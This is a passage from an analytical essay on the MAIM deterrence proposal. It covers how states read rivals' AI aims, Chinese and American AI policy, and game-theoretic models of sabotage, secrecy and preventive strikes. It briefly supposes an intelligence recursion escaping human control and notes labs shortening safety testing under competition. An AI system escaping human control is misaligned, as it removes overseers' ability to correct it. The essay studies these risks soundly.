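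A state that wanted only safety could therefore do everything in their sentence.

| What B does | Why a state bent on dominance would do it | Why a state that wants only safety would do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Buries or scatters its chips** | To keep its bid for dominance alive | To avoid losing an expensive and useful project |
| **Tightens secrecy and hunts for intruders** | To hide how far it has got | To stop theft and sabotage |
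| **Refuses inspections** | Because inspectors might expose the bid | Because inspectors might show A where to strike |
| **Refuses talks** | Because an agreement would slow it down | Because its public would see talks under threat as surrender |

There is some evidence for the last of these reasons. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, summarised by HKU, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested ways Chinese leaders might justify concessions in a territorial dispute. Accepting United Nations mediation or citing the costs of conflict made concessions more popular. Presenting them as a response to American military threats made them less popular than giving no justification, especially among nationalists. How far public opinion constrains Chinese leaders is uncertain, but the threat itself could make it harder for them to agree to talks.

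Still, Hendrycks and Khoja are right to include refusal as well as hardening. Hardening reveals little about a state under threat, but refusing talks and inspections should reveal more, because a state that wants safety has more to gain from them than a state bent on dominance. How much more a refusal reveals depends on what the threatening state is asking for.

Suppose again that B could be any of 100 states, of which 20 are greedy and 80 want only safety, and that all 100 harden their projects under threat. Suppose also that 18 of the greedy states would refuse inspections. If A demanded one-sided access to B's datacentres while continuing its sabotage, perhaps 60 of the 80 states that want only safety would refuse too. The chance that a state which refused was greedy would then be 18 in 78, or 23 per cent, barely above the 20 per cent before A asked. If A suspended its sabotage and offered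 to open its own datacentres on the same terms, perhaps only 8 of the 80 would refuse, and the chance would be 18 in 26, or 69 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and A could not know the real ones. A government that thought its own threat harmless would probably also underestimate how many security-seekers would refuse. Mistrust alone could account for many refusals, as it did for failures to cooperate in Yoder and Haynes's experiment.

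Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect Russia to distrust American promises about superintelligence. B has no better reason to trust A's promise to sabotage only an aggressor.

A might still have grounds to stop B's project without knowing B's motive, since an intelligence recursion that escaped human control would endanger A whether B had begun it out of greed or fear. A would then be acting because the project was dangerous, and would not need to believe that B was belligerent. The distinction would matter after the sabotage, when A had to decide whether to prepare for further attacks or offer B a way to feel safe.

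## What the American and Chinese AI programmes are for

The United States and China are the most likely targets of a sabotage threat. Either country's programme could be a bid for dominance, an effort not to fall behind, or mainly a commercial venture that the government supports to promote economic growth. The public record contains some evidence for each reading.

### American aims

The most direct official call for a race came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2024 annual report recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Mateusz, who wrote about the race at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the recommendation and adds that the journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the Commission for citing no evidence that China's government meant to gain a decisive advantage through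 AGI. The commissioners may still have believed that it did. A Chinese official who read the report would learn that some of Congress's advisers wanted the US to get AGI first, but would have to guess whether they wanted this out of ambition or fear.

Some company leaders have been more explicit about what the winner should do. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" while keeping advanced chips from its rivals. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, authoritarian countries would then have to either become liberal democracies, in return for a share of AI's economic benefits, or face a superior army. Amodei presents this as a way to protect democracy, but the Chinese Communist Party could only see it as a plan to end its rule. Leopold Aschenbrenner,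 a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the same year that AI would bring a "decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake, which could be evidence of either ambition or fear.

Two of the three people who proposed MAIM also helped to promote the race. Schmidt chaired a national commission that in 2021 called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In January 2025, less than two months before "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared, Wang told President Trump in a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that "America Must Win the AI War". MAIM would restrain an American bid for dominance as well as a Chinese one, but anyone in Beijing who remembered the advertisement might doubt that Wang wanted to restrain the American one.

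The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The plan's proposals were mostly economic. The administration wanted to remove regulations, build infrastructure faster and spread American technology abroad, though it also wanted the Department of Defense to buy more AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. On this evidence, the administration mostly wanted to dominate the market, a milder aim than Amodei's.

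The wording still did some damage in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark, but it fits Glaser's argument that a hostile policy can strengthen the other side's hard-liners.

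There is also good evidence that American officials were afraid of losing. The Biden administration restricted chip exports partly because some of its members believed that whichever country reached AGI first would keep its lead for good. In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real danger for AI safety was another country setting the standard. He may have been expressing fear or claiming that the United States was in charge.

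The commercial reading has plenty of support too. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every policy it wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for a single year at $650 billion. Companies committing that much have a strong reason to tell Washington that the country must not slow down, whatever they privately think about China.

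### What Chinese plans promise

In 2017, China's government set the goal of making the country the world's "primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). The government's later plans have mostly concerned the use of AI throughout the economy.

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued its AI Plus policy, which set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The council wanted AI used on farms, in schools and in elder care, and promised to support open-source models. It also sought breakthroughs in chips and very large computing clusters, and a greater ability to use AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". Transformer points out that the policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

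In the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, the Chinese government pledged to "explore pathways" towards AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document. But it is one phrase in a long plan, and Caixin Global (2026) found the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* takes the brief and careful wording as a sign that Beijing is still focused on applications it can use soon.

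Some of the strongest language in China's plan is about chips. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) connects a promise of "extraordinary measures" with China's bid to lead in AI and quantum technology. In Euclera's translation, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and other weak links in its supply chains. The plan uses milder language for its AI research priorities, which include interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs. Because China is under American export controls, it would want its own chips whether its motive was greed or fear.

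The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan also prioritises the army's transition to "intelligentised" warfare, which involves AI, autonomous weapons and networked information.

Chinese diplomats present the country's AI programme as peaceful. In June 2026, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). China came closest to an official position on superintelligence in October, when Wang Yi, its top diplomat, said that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI's development "under human control", according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A greedy state could just as easily make these statements. President Xi Jinping sounded more competitive in April 2025, when he told the Politburo,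 the Party's top decision-making body, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Mazarr and Mueller both doubt that China's leaders see AI as a sprint. According to Mazarr, most reports agree that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. These experts also think that open-source models, though less powerful, could win China global influence in the long run. Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Beijing might choose to be a "fast follower". It would let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it could of their research, and rely on being better at applying the technology. Beijing might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

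Several China specialists broadly agree that China is not racing to build AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the race a powerful but misleading narrative and says that China's strategy prioritises long-term development. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a state-led AGI project would need to do. China has also limited its own companies' purchases of American chips. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing required companies to get approval before buying it, and that remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested none had been sold. A government that expected AGI to decide its fate within a few years would probably have wanted those chips, whereas one that expected a long contest, or feared a sudden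 American embargo, might prefer to build up its own industry.

The fullest argument on the other side is Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025. It describes AGI as a top-priority Party project and traces it from the 2017 plan through an AGI institute founded in Beijing in 2020, a set of city policies in 2023 and Xi's remarks to the Politburo. It argues that the choice between AGI and practical applications is a false one, since applications bring growth and legitimacy while frontier research gives the Party control of the most important technology.

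The article is persuasive about the Party's ambition but less so about its pursuit of AGI. Xi did not use the term in the remarks the article quotes. The article also treats targets for smart devices and AI agents as targets for applied AGI, and by that standard almost any modern industrial policy would be an AGI programme. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI.

Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the 2026 plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so the term can no longer be safely taken to mean general-purpose AI. She still judges Beijing to be "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but not convinced that it will change everything. Many of the Chinese scientists who want AGI expect it to require robots that learn from the physical world, which would take much longer than automating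 software research.

The best evidence against Mazarr and Mueller is what Chinese laboratories are doing. In February 2026, MiniMax, a company its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed that AI was generating 80 per cent of its newly committed code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported that its system fed records of its own work back into training and had discovered more than 100 new model designs in two days. These are the developers' own claims, but if they are roughly right, both are moving towards what American companies call recursive self-improvement, though Qian notes that neither used the phrase. The releases of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 in 2026 also surprised people who had thought that Chinese laboratories were not focused on the frontier, according to a later article in The Wire China.

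Mazarr and Mueller therefore seem to be right about most of China's published policy, but that policy is a poor guide to how close Chinese laboratories are to an intelligence recursion. The fast-follower strategy also works only while China can still catch up. If a recursion gave the United States a large lead within months, Beijing would have to abandon the strategy or accept defeat, and it might change its policy very quickly.

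China could look threatening even if it were content to follow. Mueller expects a fast follower to make espionage a priority, so Americans would find more Chinese intruders in their laboratories. As Buchanan showed, the Americans would struggle to tell whether those intruders meant to copy the work or sabotage it.

### Acts that would separate the two kinds of state

Words and plans leave much uncertain about a state's aims, so an intelligence agency would want to watch what each state does. As in Kydd's model, an act helps distinguish greedy states from security-seeking ones only if the two types would do it at different rates.

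| Act | What a greedy state would do | What a security-seeking state would do | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secrecy** | Hide how close it is to dominance | Hide its work from thieves and saboteurs | Hardly |
| **Military integration** | Use AI to coerce or conquer | Use AI to defend itself | Only if the forces are of little use for defence |
| **Chip stockpiling** | Buy all it can to get ahead | Buy all it can to avoid falling behind or being cut off | Hardly |
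| **Open release of models** | Release them while behind, or to make others dependent, and stop once ahead | Release them for commercial reasons, and perhaps continue once ahead | A little, and only if the state is ahead |
| **Voluntary pause** | Pause if it is behind or can cheat | Pause if it expects others to do the same | Yes, if the state is ahead and others can check |
| **Acceptance of inspection** | Refuse, or show only part of the project | Accept if inspection is mutual and does not help an attacker | Yes, on those terms |

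Secrecy, military integration and chip stockpiling are the acts most likely to alarm a rival, but they reveal the least about motive. Suppose state A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that state B is greedy. Suppose that 90 per cent of greedy states and 80 per cent of security-seeking states would do each of these things, and that they decide on each separately. If A sees B do all three, the chance that B is greedy rises only to 26 per cent. A single act that 90 per cent of greedy states but only 30 per cent of security-seeking states would commit would raise it to 43 per cent.

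These figures are invented, but the real evidence is probably even weaker. A state that feared attack would tend to do all three things for the same reason, so A would learn even less from the second and third than from the first. An official briefing that listed all three in a row could still make a very strong impression.

Chinese companies have released many of their AI models openly, but this is only limited evidence that China does not want a monopoly on powerful AI. Graylin, who has spent 35 years in the technology business in China and the United States, attributes the releases to competition among the companies. Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud services, while DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. Openness also suits a company that is behind and needs users. The evidence would be stronger if Beijing let its companies keep releasing their best models after they had taken the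 lead. Even then, an open model capable of intelligence recursion would alarm other governments because anyone could use it.

A pause is a bigger sacrifice, especially for the state in front, and therefore more informative. But it can be hard to make one look sincere. In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, called on developers to slow down at the frontier, but they could not commit their government. Amodei also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. Two days after his essay appeared, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* interprets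 Beijing's response as a demand for an equal part in setting the rules.

Mueller warns that foreign audiences can nearly always find some word or action that fits what they already suspect, so restraint may not change their impression much. A verified pause by the American government would be better evidence than an executive's proposal, but Chinese analysts could still suspect that the United States was secretly continuing.

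Inspection lets the other side see the results for itself, but a refusal reveals much less when the terms are one-sided, as in the earlier example.

### Why an AI programme is harder to read than a weapons programme

A datacentre may not show whether a state wants weapons, whereas a missile factory at least shows that it wants missiles, even if their purpose is unclear. Graylin cites reports that the American military used a version of Claude that was about 20 months old to plan recent operations against Iran. The same model had been on sale to the public.

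The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. A state can easily pass off military work as civilian, and inspectors who looked closely enough to catch it would also see trade secrets and military weaknesses. Nuclear programmes are easier to monitor because they need distinctive facilities and occupy a narrow part of the economy.

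A government can also know less about its own companies' AI work than it would about a weapons programme. Graylin writes that neither Beijing nor Washington had known much about DeepSeek's innovations, so the company's success seems to have surprised both. If American officials had discovered the work earlier, they might have mistaken it for a government project. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argued in 2025 that all the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian, with few or no links to the army. Its author had written an earlier analysis with Graylin, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

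Chinese AI companies may not stay independent, however. Graylin accepts that the Chinese state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest, and says it has recently pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. An American analyst could see the state's stake as evidence of a national AGI project or as a rescue of a celebrated company with no conventional business model. China could also run a secret project behind the commercial competition, and the industry would look much the same from outside.

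American companies are more likely to make their government look ambitious than to hide its ambitions. Executives who need investment have reason to promise enormous power, and several of Trump's AI officials came from the same circle of companies and investors. Michael Kratsios, one of his senior technology officials, used to be a managing director at Wang's company, Scale AI. A foreign government could easily mistake an executive's boast for government policy. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential, but he admits that Washington has much less influence than the companies over what people believe about AGI. An American president who wanted to reassure China might therefore find it hard to get the message across.

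Deeper espionage might not reveal what the two programmes are for, because both governments may still be undecided about what they would do with superintelligence, including whether they would seek domination. Mateusz observes that most Americans who advocate a race do not say what the United States should do with its advantage if it wins. Beijing has pledged to "explore" AGI, and Qian expects that it may later decide to race.

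Motives can also change, as Glaser warned. If superintelligence let B's leaders disarm A without a war, even leaders who had wanted only safety might decide that disarming A was the safest course. When A judges that B is greedy, it is therefore partly predicting what B's leaders will want once they have that power. A threat of sabotage made earlier, while they are still deciding what the programme is for, could persuade them that they will never be safe until A is disarmed.

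## How a target chooses between restraint, speed, secrecy and striking first

B's leaders could respond to A's threat by stopping at the limit A has set, finishing the project sooner, hiding it, or attacking A's means of sabotage before A can use them. To choose, they need only a rough idea of how likely A is to attack in each case, and they do not have to settle what A wants.

### When stopping pays

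The inequality in the first section assumed that sabotage would cost B everything it hoped to gain. In practice, an attack might come after B had already had much of the benefit. In a simpler version, G is what B gains by going past A's line, and L is everything an attack would take away, including any part of that gain. As before, *p* is B's estimate of the chance of attack if it goes on, and *q* is its estimate of the chance if it stops. Going on is worth G − *p*L and stopping is worth −*q*L, so B does better to stop only when

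G < (*p* − *q*)L.

Let G be 3, L be 10 and *p* be 0.5. If *q* is 0.1, the right-hand side is 4 and B stops, but if *q* is 0.3, it is 2 and B goes on. A leader who thinks A only wants to deter would choose a *q* near 0.1, while one who takes the threat as notice of a preventive attack would choose 0.3 or higher.

A might respond to defiance with a louder threat, perhaps by announcing a new cyber unit or putting missiles on alert. If this raises *p* to 0.7 but also raises *q* from 0.3 to 0.5, the right-hand side is still 2 and B still goes on. If the threat raises *q* more than it raises *p*, A could even lose a deterrent that was working. With these values, once B puts *q* at 0.7 or more, even certain sabotage (*p* = 1) would not make it stop.

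Dividing both sides by L shows that B stops only if *p* − *q* is greater than G/L. If G is 3 and L is 10, stopping has to reduce the chance of attack by more than 30 percentage points.

### What stopping costs

The dispute over how much a target would lose by halting is about the ratio G/L. If it would lose about as much by halting as from an attack, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), G is nearly as large as L. With G at 9 and L at 10, stopping would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of attack by more than 90 percentage points. B would have to be almost sure both that A would attack the project if it continued and that A would spare it if it stopped.

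Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still push a determined state towards safer methods, but such a state has not been deterred. A better answer in their proposal is that A's red line covers only intelligence recursion. B could give up recursion and keep the rest of its AI industry, while an attack on its datacentres might destroy much of that industry too. Suppose recursion is worth 3 to B and the facilities A would wreck are worth 10, the same values as in the first example. B then stops if it believes A's assurance.

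The answer works better for some kinds of sabotage than for others. Covert tampering might spoil one training run but leave the datacentre intact, making L only 3.5. Even if B thinks such tampering 90 per cent likely, B will stop only if *q* is below about 0.04. A missile strike would do the full 10 of damage, but if B thinks a strike only 20 per cent likely, B will go on even if it is certain that A would spare a project that stopped. B therefore has least reason to fear the sabotage that A is most likely to carry out, so MAIM depends on B believing that A would escalate if tampering failed.

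B also loses more by stopping if A carries on, because it gives up its place in the race as well as the recursion. This might raise G from 3 to 6 and the required reduction from 30 points to 60. In his IAPS review of the debate, Delaney assumes that China makes the threat and the United States is the target, and he expects China to recognize this. He argues that a China worried enough about superintelligence to attack American projects would probably accept limits on its own projects, and would be likely to provoke escalation if it did not.

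He also suggests a way for the target to back down without seeming to. The American government could say that it had slowed its AI work because of its own worries about safety. That could spare it some of the humiliation of a public surrender, though the explanation would be less believable the more openly China had made the threat.

### Finishing sooner

So far B has had only two choices, but it can also lower *p* by working faster or more secretly, because A needs time to notice a project, decide that it is dangerous and find a way in. Suppose a project takes 24 months and has a 5 per cent chance of being attacked each month if it has not been attacked already. The chance that it finishes without being attacked is 0.95²⁴, or about 29 per cent.

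| What B does | Length of project | Monthly chance of attack | Chance of attack before it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carries on as planned** | 24 months | 5% | 71% |
| **Halves the time** | 12 months | 5% | 46% |
| **Halves the monthly risk by hiding** | 24 months | 2.5% | 46% |
| **Does both** | 12 months | 2.5% | 26% |
| **Halves the time but alarms A** | 12 months | 10% | 72% |

With G at 3, L at 10 and *q* at 0.1, B stops only if *p* is above 0.4. It would therefore stop if its only alternative were to carry on as planned. It would still stop, though only just, if it could either hurry or hide, but it would go on if it could do both. A threat that seems adequate against a state that can only stop or carry on as planned may therefore fail against one that can also hurry and hide.

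The last row of the table shows that speeding up can be self-defeating. If A sees B speeding up and doubles its efforts, B has done a lot of extra work without becoming any safer.

Rushing also makes the project less safe. Halving the time in this example reduces B's expected loss from sabotage by about 2.5. If losing control of the AI would mean a loss of 100 for B, an extra 2.5 percentage points of risk from rushing would cancel that benefit. B might easily misjudge a change that small, and it would be weighing a threat from a known rival against a kind of accident that had never happened.

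Commercial competition has already led AI companies to spend less time on safety work. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues that leading companies were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. He attributed the change partly to better testing procedures and partly to competition. A government that expected an attack on its datacentres would have a stronger reason to skip tests than a company that expected a rival product.

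Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the choice between speed and care for RAND. Each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to reach AGI first. If both choose the same pace, they have an even chance. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which represents disasters such as losing control of the AI. With W as the value of coming first and R as the value of coming second, a country that accelerates alone gains

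(0.5 − *x*)(W − R)

and pays *c*. If the gain is larger, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, two careful countries have no reason to change course, but neither do two that are already racing.

If W is 10 more than R and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 3. When *c* is 2, both countries race. When *c* is 4, both can hold back, provided each expects the other to. A country that expects its rival to race will always race too, because it will bear the cost either way and racing improves its chance of coming first.

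The model leaves out sabotage, but one can add it. If A sabotages B when B accelerates, B gains less by accelerating. Suppose this raises *x* from 0.2 to 0.35. B's gain then falls to 1.5, less than a *c* of 2, so B no longer wants to race against a careful rival. This supports MAIM, because the threat makes restraint stable even if sabotage is not certain. But it works only if A sabotages accelerating projects and spares careful ones. If A is likely to sabotage a careful project too, B may gain as much from accelerating as before.

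Abraham and colleagues also considered a race with many rounds. AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, and until it does, AI work earns a smaller return. Suppose that each country keeps to one pace throughout and that the gain from accelerating alone exceeds *c* by 1. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint lasts only if careful work earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone does. If the chance is 50 per cent, careful work has to earn at least 1 more, nine times as much. So B may find it hardest to hold back when AGI looks close, which is also when A is most likely to threaten B.

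Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and agree about the risks and rewards. They list differing perceptions among the things their model leaves out. The model can therefore show what a country would do if it expected its rival to race, but not whether a sabotage threat would lead it to expect that.

### Hiding the project

Delaney points out that if Washington thought a Chinese attack very likely and expected to give way afterwards, its best strategy might be "to not (visibly) race in the first place". The word "visibly" matters because a threat of sabotage gives B a reason to avoid being seen to race, and B can do that by stopping or by hiding.

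Hiding from a capable state is difficult. Brundage cites RAND experts' finding that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most sophisticated state hackers. B would also have to conceal chips, power supplies and staff. If A discovered the project, it would probably be more suspicious of B than if B had worked openly.

The risk of hiding can outweigh the benefit. Suppose that hiding cuts the monthly chance of attack from 5 to 2.5 per cent, but that A discovers the project after 12 months, assumes the worst, and becomes 15 per cent likely to attack in each remaining month. The chance that A attacks before the project finishes is then about 90 per cent, compared with 71 per cent if B works in the open. Hiding makes sense for B only if it thinks the chance of discovery at that point is below about 57 per cent, and governments that are proud of their secret services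 may underestimate that chance.

Hiding may become easier as training gets cheaper. A commenter on Delaney's article estimates that algorithms are becoming about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. If a system capable of intelligence recursion could be trained that cheaply, B would no longer need a datacentre that satellites could find. But the estimate is for repeating today's training runs, and a state that wanted the best AI would probably still want a very large number of chips.

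Defenders of MAIM would like B to stay visible. Delaney suggests that someone who preferred MAIM to an American race might forgo the strictest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into American projects and are less tempted to use missiles. Staying visible makes sense if B believes that a rival will leave a project alone once it sees the project is harmless, but if B doubts this, it would be helping the saboteur.

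Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who also contributed to the RAND collection, argues that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody can tell how far rivals have got. She would rather see a fast advance to AGI that other governments could follow, through published test results and measurements of computing power and energy use, than a slow one they could not. A threat of sabotage encourages speed but discourages the openness that Kreps thinks would make speed safe. A state that advanced quickly in secret would give its rivals less warning and less time to ask what it was doing.

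### Striking first

Mueller divides the ways to avert an attack on an AI project into protecting it, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the attacker. Protection includes walls, decoys and spare capacity, but he notes that the same logic can extend to preventive attacks that destroy a rival's means of attack before the rival can use or even develop them.

For B, such an attack pays if it removes enough of the danger without provoking something worse. Let *s* be the chance that A still attacks B's project after B has struck, *r* the chance that A retaliates in some other way, and H the harm that the retaliation would do. Striking and then going on is worth

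G − *s*L − *r*H.

With the first example's values, continuing without striking is worth −2 to B, and stopping is worth −1 when *q* is 0.1. Suppose B could secretly disable the computers A's hackers use, reducing the chance of an attack from 0.5 to 0.2, but with a one-in-ten chance of retaliation that would lower B's payoff by 10. Striking first would be worth 0, so B would prefer it even to accepting a promise of safety that it largely believed.

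But the result depends on whether B can disable A's hackers, who can buy new computers. If the strike reduced the chance of attack only to 0.4, it would be worth −2, no better than going on without it. Protecting its own AI project would also be a poor reason for B to bomb A's datacentres, since A could sabotage B without them. B might still want to bomb them to stop A from winning the race, and that separate motive grows if B has agreed to stop while A carries on.

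Nuclear weapons make H enormous. If missiles aimed at A's facilities carried a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear reply that would cost B 1,000, the expected cost of retaliation would be 50, far more than anything else in the example. Mueller likewise says that leaders are likely to take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. He adds that a few low-casualty missile strikes would not be enough to cripple the large American AI industry. According to Delaney, China also seems unable to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know was not nuclear.

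This restraint weakens as attacks get smaller. Mueller thinks there must be some level below which an attack has little or no chance of provoking a nuclear response, although neither side can be certain in advance where it lies. A state that expects to remain unidentified also has less reason to fear any retaliation. He advises leaders against launching secret preventive attacks on a serious adversary unless they are confident that the attack is worthwhile and are ready for the consequences if it is discovered. An attack that the target could trace would also do much to persuade it that the attacker was a danger.

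Mueller notes that desperate states have started disastrous wars, as Japan did in 1941. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI could plausibly feel similarly desperate. A state in that position compares an attack with an alternative it finds intolerable, so reducing the expected gains from attacking may not stop it.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, treats sabotage as something each side would choose for itself. In its simplest game, the United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other. If that described A accurately, MAIM could not work, because A would sabotage B whether or not B stopped. Then *q* would equal *p*, and B would gain nothing by stopping.

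Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the game includes risks that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse or loss of control. Abraham and colleagues, however, find that repeated play can help sustain restraint, because each country knows that if it accelerates now, the other will accelerate later. The results presumably differ because the studies assume different payoffs and choices. Researchers can use such games to find out which assumptions lead to sabotage, but not whether governments hold those assumptions.

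### How much the prize seems to be worth

The expected prize makes continuing more attractive to B, but B must also consider that it gives A more reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash studied the second effect. They examined three scenarios in which the pressure to attack early might lead to war, and judged preventive war over AGI unlikely. This is somewhat reassuring for a target deciding whether it can safely stop, but their judgement is mostly about large attacks. B cannot infer from it that *q* is low, because *q* also covers covert sabotage and may rise if A gets AGI first and wants to keep its monopoly.

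The newsletter Import AI quotes another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, on the beliefs that would make an attack most likely. Leaders would have to expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", and the risk would be higher still if they also expected rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. According to Import AI, this creates a dilemma for government advisers, because not telling leaders about powerful AI seems irresponsible, but a leader who fully believed in it might be more willing to attack.

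MAIM has the same problem. Its threat is credible only if governments believe that a rival's superintelligence would be decisive, because otherwise they would have little reason to risk sabotage. So the argument that raises B's estimate of *p* also gives B reason to raise its estimate of *q*. It raises G as well, since a technology that rivals would attack to stop is presumably worth having. B therefore becomes less willing to stop, unless the same belief also makes it think it has much more to lose from an attack.

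RAND says its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI. In one series, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised a simulated American national security adviser. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

This agrees with Burdette and Demelash, but it is not independent proof. The participants knew they were in an exercise, responded to someone else's scenario, and risked nothing by being aggressive. They were also advising the American side, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would do. Exercises are better at revealing options and arguments that planners have overlooked. They can also show that people given the same facts disagree because they hold different beliefs about the prize. RAND's formal models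 cannot show this if they assume everyone shares the same beliefs.

### Delaney's estimates

In his IAPS review, Delaney put numbers on the whole chain of events, again with China as the state that makes the threat.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| **China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence** | 70% |
| **If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months** | 60% |
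| **If both of these happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war** | 60% |

Delaney counts China as losing nearly all its power if the Communist Party falls or the country stops being a great power. Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that sabotage and the threat of it will slow AI development by at least six months.

The 25 per cent is the chance that China causes a six-month delay and the United States then backs down, which does not quite match his description. By his definition, the first two steps already produce such a delay, and their probabilities multiply to 42 per cent.

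His chain also leaves out the outcome that advocates of MAIM most want, in which the United States stops at the line and China never attacks, so the second step does not happen. Delaney recognises that Washington might choose not to race because it foresaw an attack, but he gives no separate estimate for this. His closest estimate, the 60 per cent for the third step, concerns a state that China has already attacked. Such a state knows the threat was serious, which makes *p* easier to judge. It also has more reason to be angry and to doubt that stopping would end the attacks.

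He gives sensible reasons for and against that step. The American public does not much care about dominating the world through AI and would strongly prefer to avoid nuclear war. But hawks could portray a settlement as weakness, development might continue in underground or scattered datacentres, and Washington might think China was bluffing because it has issued so many "final warnings" without acting on them.

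Readers of the article reached quite different figures. One put the first step at 90 per cent, the second at 95 per cent for low-level sabotage but only 20 per cent for direct strikes, and the third at 70 per cent. The three figures for low-level sabotage multiply to about 60 per cent. The reader warned that the steps were closely connected, because China would be more likely to keep sabotaging American projects if it could see the sabotage working. Another reader thought Delaney's 70 per cent was too high, because the Party's elderly leaders would find the danger outlandish and confident technology executives could always assure them that China was close behind.

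These numbers help show where people disagree. Much of the gap between 25 and 60 per cent comes from different definitions of sabotage, since almost everyone thinks hacking is more likely than missile strikes. But nobody has observed a confrontation of this kind, so the numbers are careful opinions that we can't check against a record of how often targets back down.

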